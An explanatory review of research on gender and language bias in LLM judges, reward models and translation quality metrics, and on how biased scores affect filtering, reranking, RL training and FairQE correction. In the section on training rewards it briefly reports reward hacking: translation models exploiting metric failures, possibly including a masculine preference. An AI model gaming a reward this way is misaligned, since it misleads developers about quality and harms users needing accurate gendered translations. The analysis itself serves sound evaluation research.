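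When language models compare two texts, the author's stated gender seems to matter little. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to choose the better text in 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of creative texts. They added a note saying that a man wrote one text and a woman the other, then swapped the labels.

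Swapping the gender labels changed how often a judge chose the first text, with shifts ranging from 6 percentage points in favor of women to 4 in favor of men. No model consistently preferred one gender across both sets, and with 100 pairs, shifts this small could be due to chance. Other labels had much larger effects. Labeling one creative text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points toward the text labeled 2025. The judges' explanations never mentioned the gender labels, but they rarely mentioned the dates either, so the omission is weak evidence that the judges ignored gender.

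Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, seem to have found a much stronger effect. They took pairs of answers in which one was better and added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. They counted how often a judge that had first chosen correctly changed its choice. The 11 LLM judges did so in 8.9% to 27.8% of cases, with DeepSeek-R1 the most stable.

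They also tested seven reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The reward models' choices changed in 15.2% to 35.2% of cases.

These figures probably overstate gender bias, and as published they don't separate statements about women from statements about men. A judge might mark down an answer about arithmetic that begins with "I am a woman" because the sentence is off topic. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence without gender, such as "I am a morning person", would show how much of the effect comes from irrelevance. The study by Marioriyad and colleagues avoids this problem because both texts carry a label, which may be why its effects are much smaller.

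Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence that a more accurate judge is not necessarily more robust. On the original pairs, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the better answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet o4-mini changed 18.9% of its correct choices after the gender statement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 16.3%.

### Stereotyped and sexist content

Early work on gender bias in evaluators of texts other than translations focused on metrics rather than prompted language models. According to Zaranis and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured gender bias in BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT, which compare a text with a reference. They used English coreference examples, in which the reader must work out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Qiu and colleagues (2023) looked for gender bias in metrics that score image captions, including CLIPScore, which compares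 the caption with the picture.

Reward models for images show a similar problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that their scores differ by the gender and race of the person shown, and that prompts about occupations produce many of the largest differences.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) defines gender bias in reward models that score text partly as a preference for stereotypes. One of its tests gives a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The leading reward models tended to score the stereotyped continuation higher for gender and profession, but the contradicting one higher for race and religion. An average over all four categories would be close to zero and hide both tendencies.

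Their second test is closer to the translation protocol. It changes only the pronoun in an English sentence about an occupation, so that the sentence refers to a man, a woman or a person of unstated gender. The five models they studied in depth were not all biased in the same direction. The model that showed the least bias on one of the two tests had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on the other, so passing one gender test does not predict the result of another.

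Across 24 models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes, the correlation was −0.37. Higher benchmark scores therefore did not come with a comparable improvement on gender, but with only 24 models the negative correlation could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that better reward models are more sexist.

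Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, used "gender bias" in another sense, to mean a judge's failure to notice gender-biased content in an answer. A judge may fail in this way without preferring the masculine *accademico* to the feminine *accademica*, and a judge that does prefer *accademico* may still recognize an openly sexist remark.

Later results suggest that reward models have this weakness too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that they can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a group's views is not enough to prevent this. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked five reward models to choose between a safe and an unsafe answer, discrimination was the hardest category for four of them. Those four chose the safe answer in 76% to 86% of discrimination cases, compared with 90% to 96% of cases involving dangerous information.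 The category covers discrimination in general, so the figures don't show how well the models detect sexism.

### Judges built on newer models

No published study appears to have tested for gender bias in a translation judge built on a 2026 frontier model. The newest judges with published results are GPT-4.1-mini and o3, both released in 2025, and the GEMBA-DA results are for older models.

Gender research on newer models measures things other than translation evaluation. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models on an index of inclusivity. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed significant gender differences in opposite directions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed none. The index is not a translation score, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 could still score masculine translations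 higher. Because models released within months of each other differed even in the direction of their bias, it is risky to assume that a new judge will behave like GPT-4o.

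## Do language-model judges score every language by the same standard?

Language-model judges don't score every language by the same standard. When researchers gave judges the same answers in 23 languages, the average score was about half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian, on a scale from 1 to 5. The studies of gender bias compare score gaps across target languages, so their results can reflect a judge's general leniency in a language as well as its treatment of gender.

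### The same answers in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) took instructions and responses from RewardBench and a multilingual version of it that they describe as professionally translated. Four LLM judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) scored each response from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored the same responses on their own scales. All eight evaluators gave significantly different average scores to different languages.

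The 23 languages include all eight target languages of MT-GenEval, the main source of gender pairs. The table gives the averages for these eight, with English for comparison. The reward model figures are in standard deviations from each model's average.

| Language | LLM judges (1–5) | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Russian | 3.35 | +0.07 |
| Portuguese | 3.26 | −0.18 |
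| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Spanish | 3.24 | −0.27 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Hindi stands out among the LLM judges' scores. The other seven target languages are within 0.19 points of each other, so the shift affects a comparison between two of them, such as French and German, much less than one between French and Hindi.

Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was −0.81. The association was weaker for the LLM judges. The study classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, so even those with the least text are not considered low-resource.

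The shift also appeared in two other judges that the researchers class as frontier models. For GPT-4.1-mini, which Jang and colleagues used as their GEMBA-MQM judge, the highest and lowest language averages were 0.63 points apart on safety questions and 0.55 apart on difficult chat questions. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on, the gaps were 1.28 and 0.71.

The LLM judges received their instructions in the language they were judging, so differences in the wording of the instructions may have contributed. These differences can't be the only cause, because the reward models received no instructions and showed a similar pattern.

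Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that evaluators score more leniently when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability a language model assigned to the whole response. Languages with less probable responses got higher scores, but language still helped predict the score after they controlled for uncertainty.

Within a single language, the relationship between a response's probability and its score was inconsistent, though on the chat questions three of the four reward models tended to give less probable responses lower scores. An evaluator can therefore score an unfamiliar language higher and still score unfamiliar wording within it lower. This would reconcile the higher scores for Hindi with the lower scores for feminine forms, if feminine forms score lower partly because they are rare.

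### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

Developers usually validate an evaluator by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. Both responses are in the same language, so an evaluator could add a point to every Hindi score without changing which response scores higher, and its pairwise accuracy would stay the same.

For each reward model, Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages, at the middle of the model's scores, and compared the share of responses that passed in each language. Averaged over the four reward models and four types of question, the pass rates of the most and least accepted languages were 33 percentage points apart. On difficult chat questions, the gap was 43 points.

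In one case, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B gave the same poor answer a failing score in English (−4.51) and a passing score in Ukrainian (+3.57). The answer accepted the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both languages the model correctly preferred an answer that challenged the premise, so the difference in scores did not lower its pairwise accuracy.

Pairwise accuracy varied more than the researchers suggest. The eight evaluators' averages ranged from 80% to 91%, with ties counted as correct. On chat questions, Skywork-LLaMA-8B was right on 99% of English pairs, 83% of Hindi and 74% of Hebrew.

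This drop may mean that the evaluators are partly worse at telling good responses from bad ones, not simply more lenient. Zhou, Resck and colleagues calculated the language averages only from the worse response in each pair. An evaluator with poor Hindi might score bad responses too high and good ones too low, and these averages would reveal only the first error. Averages for the better responses would show whether those scores rise too.

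### Choosing between two answers

Judges that compare answers side by side also treat languages differently. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to choose between the correct answer and a wrong one to multiple-choice exam questions. They took the questions from MMMLU, which covers English and 14 other languages, and kept 11,478 per language.

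When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than chance in those two languages. The gaps were larger for the humanities and social sciences than for mathematics and engineering. Neither Swahili nor Yoruba has masculine and feminine grammatical gender, so the usual gender test can't be run in the languages where the judges were least accurate.

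When comparing an English answer with one in another language, most judges tended to favor the English answer if the question was in English, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore language. If the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still favored English, while M-Prometheus 14B favored the language of the question.

The proposed cause was again familiarity, but in the opposite direction, with judges preferring answers to which they assigned a higher probability. An answer's improbability correlated with the judge's preference for it at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Language explained some of the rest, especially for Yoruba.

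The preference for English and the higher scores for lower-resource languages come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. A judge that scores a single Hindi response has no English response to compare it with. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which judges gave single answers lower scores in low-resource languages. Differences in answer quality could explain part of the disagreement between those studies and the finding of higher scores, since a judge that has trouble telling good answers from bad would underrate correct answers and overrate poor ones.

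### Do verdicts agree from one language to the next?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. They gave five judges, including GPT-4o, correct answers from five tasks in a total of 25 languages. They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average was about 0.3.

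Kappa was even lower for translation, ranging from 0.08 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 0.17 for GPT-4o with yes-or-no verdicts. These figures overstate the disagreement because the judges accepted most of the translations. Qwen accepted 92%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts would match about 86% of the time, and its kappa implies that the actual verdicts matched about 87% of the time. However, there was little overlap between the few items rejected in one language and those rejected in another.

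GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, but matched across languages only about 79% of the time. Kappa is therefore not a reliable measure of how often verdicts change, though it indicates whether a judge gives negative verdicts to the same content in each language. Some differences on the translation task may be justified, since human reference translations can vary in quality between languages.

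Newer results are similar. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas of 0.20 to 0.55 for its unmodified judge on six datasets and notes that a judge can be consistent and still be systematically wrong.

Combining judges is only a partial remedy. Fu and Liu found that a majority vote of three open-weight models was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three, but slightly less consistent than that model for yes-or-no verdicts on translations (0.073 against 0.078). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges for multilingual work or low-resource languages, and lists only one that merged verdicts from several judges.

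### A preference for machine-translated text

Judges may also reward the style of machine translation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave judges a human-written text and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. They used 200 examples in each of 30 languages and showed every pair in both orders. They counted how often the judge chose the machine-translated version, leaving out pairs where its choice changed with the order.

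GPT-4o rarely chose the machine version in high-resource languages but chose it much more often in low-resource ones. The researchers use "bias severity" for the share of counted pairs in which a judge chooses the machine version, but a judge prefers that version overall only if the share exceeds 0.5. A judge they fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 0.247 in one test, so it chose the human text in about three-quarters of those pairs.

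Zhang, Chen and colleagues link the preference for machine versions to two properties: the judge's internal representations of them are closer to English, and it can predict them more easily from an English translation. The second property could matter for gender, though they did not test this. If a model assigns a higher probability to *accademico* than to *accademica* as the translation of "academic", a judge that rewards predictability would favor the masculine version.

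### The evidence from M-GATE

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language models' grammar and translation, provides the main contrary evidence. Models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored from 1 to 5 how much of the original meaning survived. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the same results, which covered 12 languages.

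| Languages | Correlation between judge and human averages | Judge average minus human average |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Mid-resource | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| Low-resource | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| All | 0.78 | −0.21 |

Agreement was no weaker for low-resource languages, but the judges compared one English text with another and never read the Tigrinya or Dzongkha in between. Burkert and colleagues chose this design because they consider judges unreliable at reading low-resource languages directly. Their result is good evidence that judges can compare English texts, but it doesn't contradict the findings about text in other languages.

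The method also can't detect most errors in grammatical gender. If a model translates "academic" as *accademico* where the context requires *accademica*, the judges can't see the error because both words translate back into English as "academic".

The last column of the table shows that scores can shift even when rankings agree. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding a constant to one set doesn't change it. The judges ordered the texts about equally well in all three groups, but relative to the linguists' scores, theirs were about 0.3 points higher for the low-resource group than for the other two.

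The language a sentence had passed through was hidden from both the judges and the linguists, so knowledge of it can't have caused this shift. The shift probably comes from the English texts, perhaps because low-resource languages lead to different kinds of damage, which the judges penalize less than people do. It affects comparisons between groups of languages, but not comparisons of two models on the same languages.

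### What cancels in a gender comparison

A constant shift between languages cancels when researchers subtract the two scores in a minimal pair, but not in other comparisons. Suppose a judge scores translations from 0 to 100, takes 3 points off feminine versions in both Italian and Hindi, and adds 10 points to everything in Hindi. (A half-point shift on a scale from 1 to 5 equals about 13 points here.) The scores below are invented, and the translations are equally good.

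| | Italian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine version | 70 | 80 |
| Feminine version | 67 | 77 |
| Masculine minus feminine | 3 | 3 |
| Feminine-to-masculine score ratio | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Versions that pass at 68 | Masculine only | Both |
| Versions that pass at 78 | Neither | Masculine only |
| Average score | 68.5 | 78.5 |

The difference between masculine and feminine scores is 3 points in both languages, which correctly shows the same preference. The ratio of the scores makes the judge look slightly more biased in Italian. A pass mark of 68 excludes only the feminine translations in Italian and nothing in Hindi. A pass mark of 78 excludes everything in Italian and only the feminine translations in Hindi. A ranking by average score puts Hindi 10 points ahead, although the translations are equally good.

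The distortion of the ratio is small, but some of the differences that researchers report are also small. Jang and colleagues' ratios for GPT-4.1-mini had a spread of only 0.009 across languages. If a translation scores 80 and the ratio is 0.97, adding 10 points to both versions' scores raises the ratio to 0.973. That shift could account for about a third of the spread even if the judge treated gender the same way in every language.

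Subtraction removes a shift only if the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence shift by the same amount, though that amount can vary from sentence to sentence. But languages also differ in how widely scores spread. In the reward models that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested, the spread was about a fifth narrower in Hindi than in English. If the Hindi scores in the example were compressed by a fifth, the 3-point gap would shrink to 2.4, and the judge would seem less biased in Hindi.

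Scores near the top of the scale cause a similar problem. Aya Expanse 32B averaged 4.74 out of 5 for the difficult chat questions in Hindi, which leaves little room for a better version to score higher. When both versions get the maximum score, they tie and the results don't show the preference.

A separate pass mark for each language narrows the gap in acceptance rates between languages but doesn't close it. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues subtracted each language's average shift, which has the same effect, the gap fell from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. The correction also depends on identifying the language correctly. In a test with Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labeled 44% of the texts as English, and 75% of them passed under the English pass mark instead of the intended 50%.

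None of these studies measured gender, and most tested judges on answers to questions rather than on translations. The combined effect on gender comparisons is therefore an inference from two separate sets of results. Researchers who have already scored minimal pairs in several languages could test it without new experiments by publishing each language's average score and masculine-minus-feminine difference alongside the ratio.

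## What happens when biased scores are used to build translation systems?

Developers use evaluators' scores to filter training data, choose among candidate translations and reward a model during training. A preference for masculine wording can affect a translation system at each stage. Researchers have simulated the effect on filtering and tested the effect on candidate choice in one experiment. No published study appears to have measured how biased rewards change the gender of a system's translations.

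Developers can use scores in all three ways to build a single system. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes how the team built a family of open translation models. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each source text twice, and the team kept the sources whose two translations differed most in their MetricX 24 scores. Gemini then wrote 128 translations of each of these sources, and the team used MetricX 24 to select the best. The team trained the models on the results, then trained them further using MetricX 24 XXL as one of the rewards. It also used MetricX 24 to evaluate the finished models, so a bias in this metric could affect both the training and the test that should reveal it. Jang and colleagues found that two smaller versions of MetricX 24 score feminine translations lower, but they did not test XXL.

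### Filtering training data

Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024), in *Tower*, filtered the training data for a family of open translation models based on Meta's Llama 2. They removed translation pairs from the web that scored below 0.75 on COMETKiwi 22, then removed fine-tuning examples that scored below 0.85 on a combination of xCOMET models.

In Zaranis and colleagues' Italian test of COMETKiwi 23 XXL, a threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of masculine versions and 63% of feminine ones when the source left gender open. At these rates, a collection of 1,000 masculine and 1,000 feminine translations would keep 750 and 630, so the feminine share would fall from 50% to about 46%. A collection of 800 masculine and 200 feminine translations would keep 600 and 126, and the feminine share would fall from 20% to about 17%.

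Running the same filter again on the same data would remove nothing more, but the loss could accumulate if a system trained on the filtered data generated the training data for the next system. If each system reproduced the gender balance of its training data and developers applied an equally biased filter each time, the feminine share would fall from 50% to about 37% after three rounds. This is only an illustration, since real systems can exaggerate or reduce an imbalance in their data.

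The loss should be much smaller when the English states the person's gender. For such sentences, COMETKiwi 23 XXL scored correct feminine translations into Italian at 99.1% of the score of correct masculine ones on average. The filter would therefore mostly remove feminine translations of sentences like the one about Tymoshenko. But a system relies on those sentences to learn what to write when the English leaves gender open.

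Zaranis and colleagues counted which translations would pass the filter but did not train a system on them. The nearest evidence about trained systems comes from Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. They compared Llama 2 with two models built from it, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. TowerBase had further training on text that included filtered translations, and TowerInstruct had that training plus fine-tuning on instructions. They took English sentences about people's occupations, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and counted the masculine and feminine forms in each model's Italian translations.

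| Model | Masculine share when the source gives no gender | Accuracy when the source says "she" | Accuracy when the source says "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3% | 23.3% | 80.8% |
| TowerBase 7B | 85.6% | 22.6% | 78.4% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 75.2% | 52.0% | 72.9% |

Further training on filtered translations left the masculine share almost unchanged. The filter may still have kept that share higher than it would otherwise have been, but there is no version of TowerBase trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Alves and colleagues list no threshold for Italian, so it is unclear how strict the Italian filter was.

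TowerInstruct's fine-tuning data included examples from MT-GenEval, in which half the people are women. This, rather than filtering, may explain the model's lower masculine share. Manna and colleagues write that they don't know which part of the fine-tuning caused the improvement.

### Choosing among candidate translations

A translation model assigns probabilities to possible next words. With greedy decoding, it picks the most probable word each time, producing one translation. With quality-aware decoding, it generates many candidate translations by random sampling, and a program uses an evaluator to choose one.

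*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) describes two common ways to choose among candidate translations. Reranking scores each candidate with a QE metric and keeps the highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each candidate against all the others, as if they were reference translations, and keeps the one with the highest average score.

MBR decoding could favor the masculine even with an unbiased metric. If 40 of 50 candidates use *accademico* and ten use *accademica*, a masculine candidate will match more of the others and tend to score higher. Reranking avoids this problem because it scores each candidate separately, but any gender bias in the QE metric directly affects which candidate is chosen.

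Zaranis and colleagues tested reranking by using TowerInstruct-v0.2 to translate MT-GenEval sentences that leave gender open into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Portuguese. For each sentence, they sampled 50 candidates and chose the one that scored highest on either COMETKiwi 22 or COMETKiwi 23 XXL. They determined a translation's gender by looking for words that appear in only the masculine or only the feminine human reference. They then subtracted masculine matches from feminine ones, so a negative result means more masculine translations. The results are averages over the six languages, and the match figures appear to be percentage points.

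| Method | COMET-22 score against the feminine reference | COMET-22 score against the masculine reference | Feminine minus masculine matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.73 | 88.45 | −45.67 |
| Reranking with COMETKiwi 22 | 87.66 | 89.39 | −46.84 |
| Reranking with COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 87.46 | 89.11 | −43.47 |

Without reranking, TowerInstruct produced a gap of 45.67 points. Reranking with COMETKiwi 22 widened the gap by 1.17 points, and reranking with COMETKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it by 2.20, both small changes by comparison. Reranking amplified gender bias with only one of the two metrics, although Zaranis and colleagues write in their introduction that it amplifies the bias.

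COMETKiwi 23 XXL has a stronger masculine preference than COMETKiwi 22 on minimal pairs, yet it selected fewer masculine translations. Sampled candidates differ in many words besides the gendered ones, and those differences may have affected its scores more. A metric's preference on minimal pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on a system's output.

Greedy decoding may also be the wrong baseline for judging the metrics. Suppose a model gives the masculine form a 70% probability in every sentence. Greedy decoding would always produce the masculine form, but about 15 of 50 sampled candidates would be feminine. If the evaluator's scores did not depend on gender, reranking would choose a feminine translation about 30% of the time. This would reduce the gap even though the scores did not favor the correct gender.

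COMETKiwi 22 produced no such reduction and COMETKiwi 23 XXL produced only a small one, so both may have pushed the output toward masculine forms. Alternatively, nearly all the candidates for most sentences may have had the same gender, leaving the metrics little to choose from. A random candidate from each set of 50 would be the right baseline.

The apparent gains in quality are also uncertain. Reranking raised COMET-22 scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points, but COMET-22 belongs to the same family as the COMETKiwi metrics and may share their errors, so both could score the same candidate too highly. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) describes a related problem, in which the score used for selection improves without a matching improvement in quality. When Alves and colleagues tested MBR decoding on an earlier Tower model, they tried to avoid this problem by choosing candidates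 with COMET-22 and measuring quality with BLEURT. The BLEURT scores also improved.

### Scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several translations of a sentence, an evaluator scores them, and the training program makes the model more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. The scores often come from trained metrics. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) uses COMETKiwi 23, *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) uses xCOMET XXL, and *PEGRL* (2026) combines COMETKiwi with a measure of word or character overlap.

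Other developers use LLM judges. In *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. In *SSR-Zero* (2025), the model scores its own translations from 0 to 100. If such a model defaults to the masculine and also scores masculine wording higher, training could reinforce that default.

Even a tiny preference can have a large effect in this kind of training. *PEGRL* and *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each translation with others of the same sentence. In its standard form, the method converts each score into an "advantage":

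Advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a translation more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a group has four translations that are identical except for gender. If the three masculine versions score 0.84 and the feminine version scores 0.81, the advantages are +0.58 for each masculine version and −1.73 for the feminine one. If the feminine version scores 0.839 instead, the gap is only 0.001, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages.

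Real groups also contain differences in wording and accuracy, which increase the standard deviation and weaken the effect of gender. If an LLM judge gives both gendered forms 95, the tie doesn't push the model toward either form, but it also doesn't teach the model to use the right one when the source states the gender.

A translation model can adapt closely to a metric used as a reward in training. When *ExTrans* (2025) removed the COMETKiwi reward, the model's COMETKiwi score fell from 74.23 to 60.32. This drop is weak evidence about translation quality, because the reward and the score came from the same metric.

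Models can also learn to exploit a metric's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects examples of failures in MetricX and reports that they lead to reward hacking during training. A metric's preference for masculine forms would give a model a similar way to raise its score without translating better. This would be harder to notice than many other hacks because each masculine translation of an ambiguous sentence is valid on its own.

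TranslateGemma's training combined several rewards that could favor masculine forms. An LLM judge penalized wording that didn't sound like a native speaker's, which might include rare feminine nouns. Another reward, chrF, compared each translation with a reference that Gemini had written and MetricX had helped to select. If that reference was masculine, a feminine translation would lose points.

The developers also used a general reward model, whose effect on gender is harder to predict. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that their five reward models were biased in different directions, and they suggest that each model's gender preference depends largely on its individual training run.

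Google tested TranslateGemma with automatic metrics and professional MQM ratings, but neither measured gender separately. The German results show why the metrics alone are not enough. MetricX's average error score for English–German fell from 1.63 to 1.19 after the extra training, but on a different test set professionals rated the largest TranslateGemma about the same as the original Gemma 3 (2.3 and 2.2, where lower is better). For English–Italian, the professional rating improved from 2.5 to 1.8.

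Trained metrics are known to score masculine forms higher, so using them as rewards could plausibly shift a translation model toward the masculine, but the size of any such shift is unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, once with the ordinary reward and once with a reward that gives equally valid gendered forms the same score.

### The human cost of masculine defaults

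People who need a feminine translation have to correct a masculine one. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this work by having 88 participants (professional translators and Italian high-school students) edit Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German. For each sample of 250 English sentences, the researchers collected a feminine and a masculine edit of the same output.

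Each participant edited equal numbers of sentences into each gender but never saw the same sentence twice. Participants were told which gender to use and asked to make only essential corrections. The times below are totals for 250 sentences.

| Editors and language | Source sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
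| Professionals, Italian | MT-GenEval, gender stated | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Professionals, Italian | TED talks, speaker's gender unstated | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Professionals, Italian | MT-GenEval, gender unstated | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish | MT-GenEval, gender unstated | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Professionals, German | MT-GenEval, gender unstated | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
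| Students, Italian | MT-GenEval, gender unstated | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

The feminine edits took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes, a difference of about 19 seconds per sentence. The feminine versions also needed 12.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 4.0 for the masculine versions. That is 3.2 times as many, although Savoldi and colleagues summarize the difference as four times.

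The gap was smallest when the English stated the person's gender, but even then feminine edits took 36% longer than masculine ones. Every test sentence required a choice of gender, so the average extra editing time per sentence would be lower in ordinary text. It could be close to these figures in biographies and résumés, which mention people often.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of editing one Italian sample of 5,629 words, the average length of the three that professionals edited. If the price depended on the amount of editing, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. At a fixed price per word, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra editing for the feminine version without extra pay.

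The 14% price difference depends heavily on the pricing scheme, which charges a higher rate above 10 edits per 100 words. The feminine versions averaged 10.92, so a slightly less biased system could have brought the difference to zero. The difference in working time is stronger evidence, because the researchers measured it directly. But they measured the effect of Google Translate's errors whatever their cause, so the study does not show how much of that effect came from biased evaluators.

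Automatic scores were a poor guide to the difference in editing work between feminine and masculine translations. Savoldi and colleagues compared that difference with each sentence's BLEU gap between the feminine and masculine references. The correlation was −0.19 for the amount of editing and −0.18 for time, so the BLEU gap accounted for less than 4% of the variation in either, and COMET-22 did no better.

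## Can the bias in scores be corrected?

Correction can bring the average scores of masculine and feminine translations closer together, but no tested method does so reliably for individual sentences. FairQE, which Jang and colleagues presented in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, appears to be the only published method for correcting gender bias in QE scores. It leaves the trained metric unchanged and uses an LLM to help adjust its scores. Most of the evidence for other remedies comes from tasks other than translation into gendered languages.

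### How FairQE works

FairQE has four stages, and GPT-4.1-mini does all the LLM work.

1. **Detect cues.** The LLM reads the source and the translation and lists expressions that bear on gender. Explicit cues include "she", "Mrs." and "waitress". Ambiguous ones include "doctor", singular "they" and names such as Alex. If the LLM finds no cue, the metric's score stands.
2. **Generate variants.** The LLM replaces only the gendered words to produce the missing feminine, masculine and neutral versions. If the source states the gender, it also checks whether the translation matches.
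3. **Score.** The metric scores the original translation and every variant. The LLM scores the original from 0 to 100 by deducting points for errors. Its prompt includes the variants and tells it that gender must not affect the score when the source is ambiguous.
4. **Combine.** A formula measures how much the metric's scores change with gender and gives the LLM more weight when they change more.

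For an ambiguous source, the measured bias is the spread of the metric's scores:

b_amb = highest score − lowest score, among the original and its variants

For an explicit source, it is the amount by which the metric prefers the wrong version:

b_exp = max(0, highest variant score − original score), if the original has the right gender

b_exp = max(0, original score − highest variant score), if the original has the wrong gender

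The final score follows in three steps:

B = α × b_amb + β × b_exp

w = B / (1 + B)

Final score = w × LLM score + (1 − w) × metric score

Jang and colleagues set α and β to 5. Suppose the source is ambiguous and the metric gives the original, feminine translation 0.80, the masculine variant 0.84 and the neutral one 0.78. The spread is 0.06, so B is 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 and w is 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23. If the LLM gives the original 90 out of 100, the final score is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.823.

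### Results

The table compares three metrics with and without FairQE, along with two uncorrected alternatives. The ratios are averages over six languages. The last column combines system-level and segment-level agreement with the professional ratings from WMT 2023.

| Evaluator | Feminine-to-masculine ratio | Accuracy on explicit sources, Hindi | Agreement with human ratings, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
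| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.9851 | 55.3% | 0.743 |
| COMETKiwi 22 with FairQE | 0.9936 | 74.0% | 0.812 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.9797 | 74.0% | 0.734 |
| MetricX 24 L with FairQE | 0.9841 | 79.1% | 0.806 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.9546 | 73.1% | 0.764 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL with FairQE | 0.9800 | – | – |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.9873 | 78.9% | 0.750 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4.1-mini | 0.9713 | 72.0% | 0.830 |

With COMETKiwi 22, FairQE cut the average disadvantage of feminine translations from 1.5% to 0.6%. Accuracy in Hindi rose by 18.7 percentage points, to about the level of GEMBA-MQM with the same LLM. In Arabic, FairQE raised MetricX 24 L's accuracy from 34.1% to 56.0%, which is little better than always choosing the masculine translation. Jang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for feminine and masculine sources, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors affect both equally.

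The correction can also go too far. With COMETKiwi 23 XL, it moved the German ratio from 0.9906 to 1.0224, which now favors the feminine and is more than twice as far from parity.

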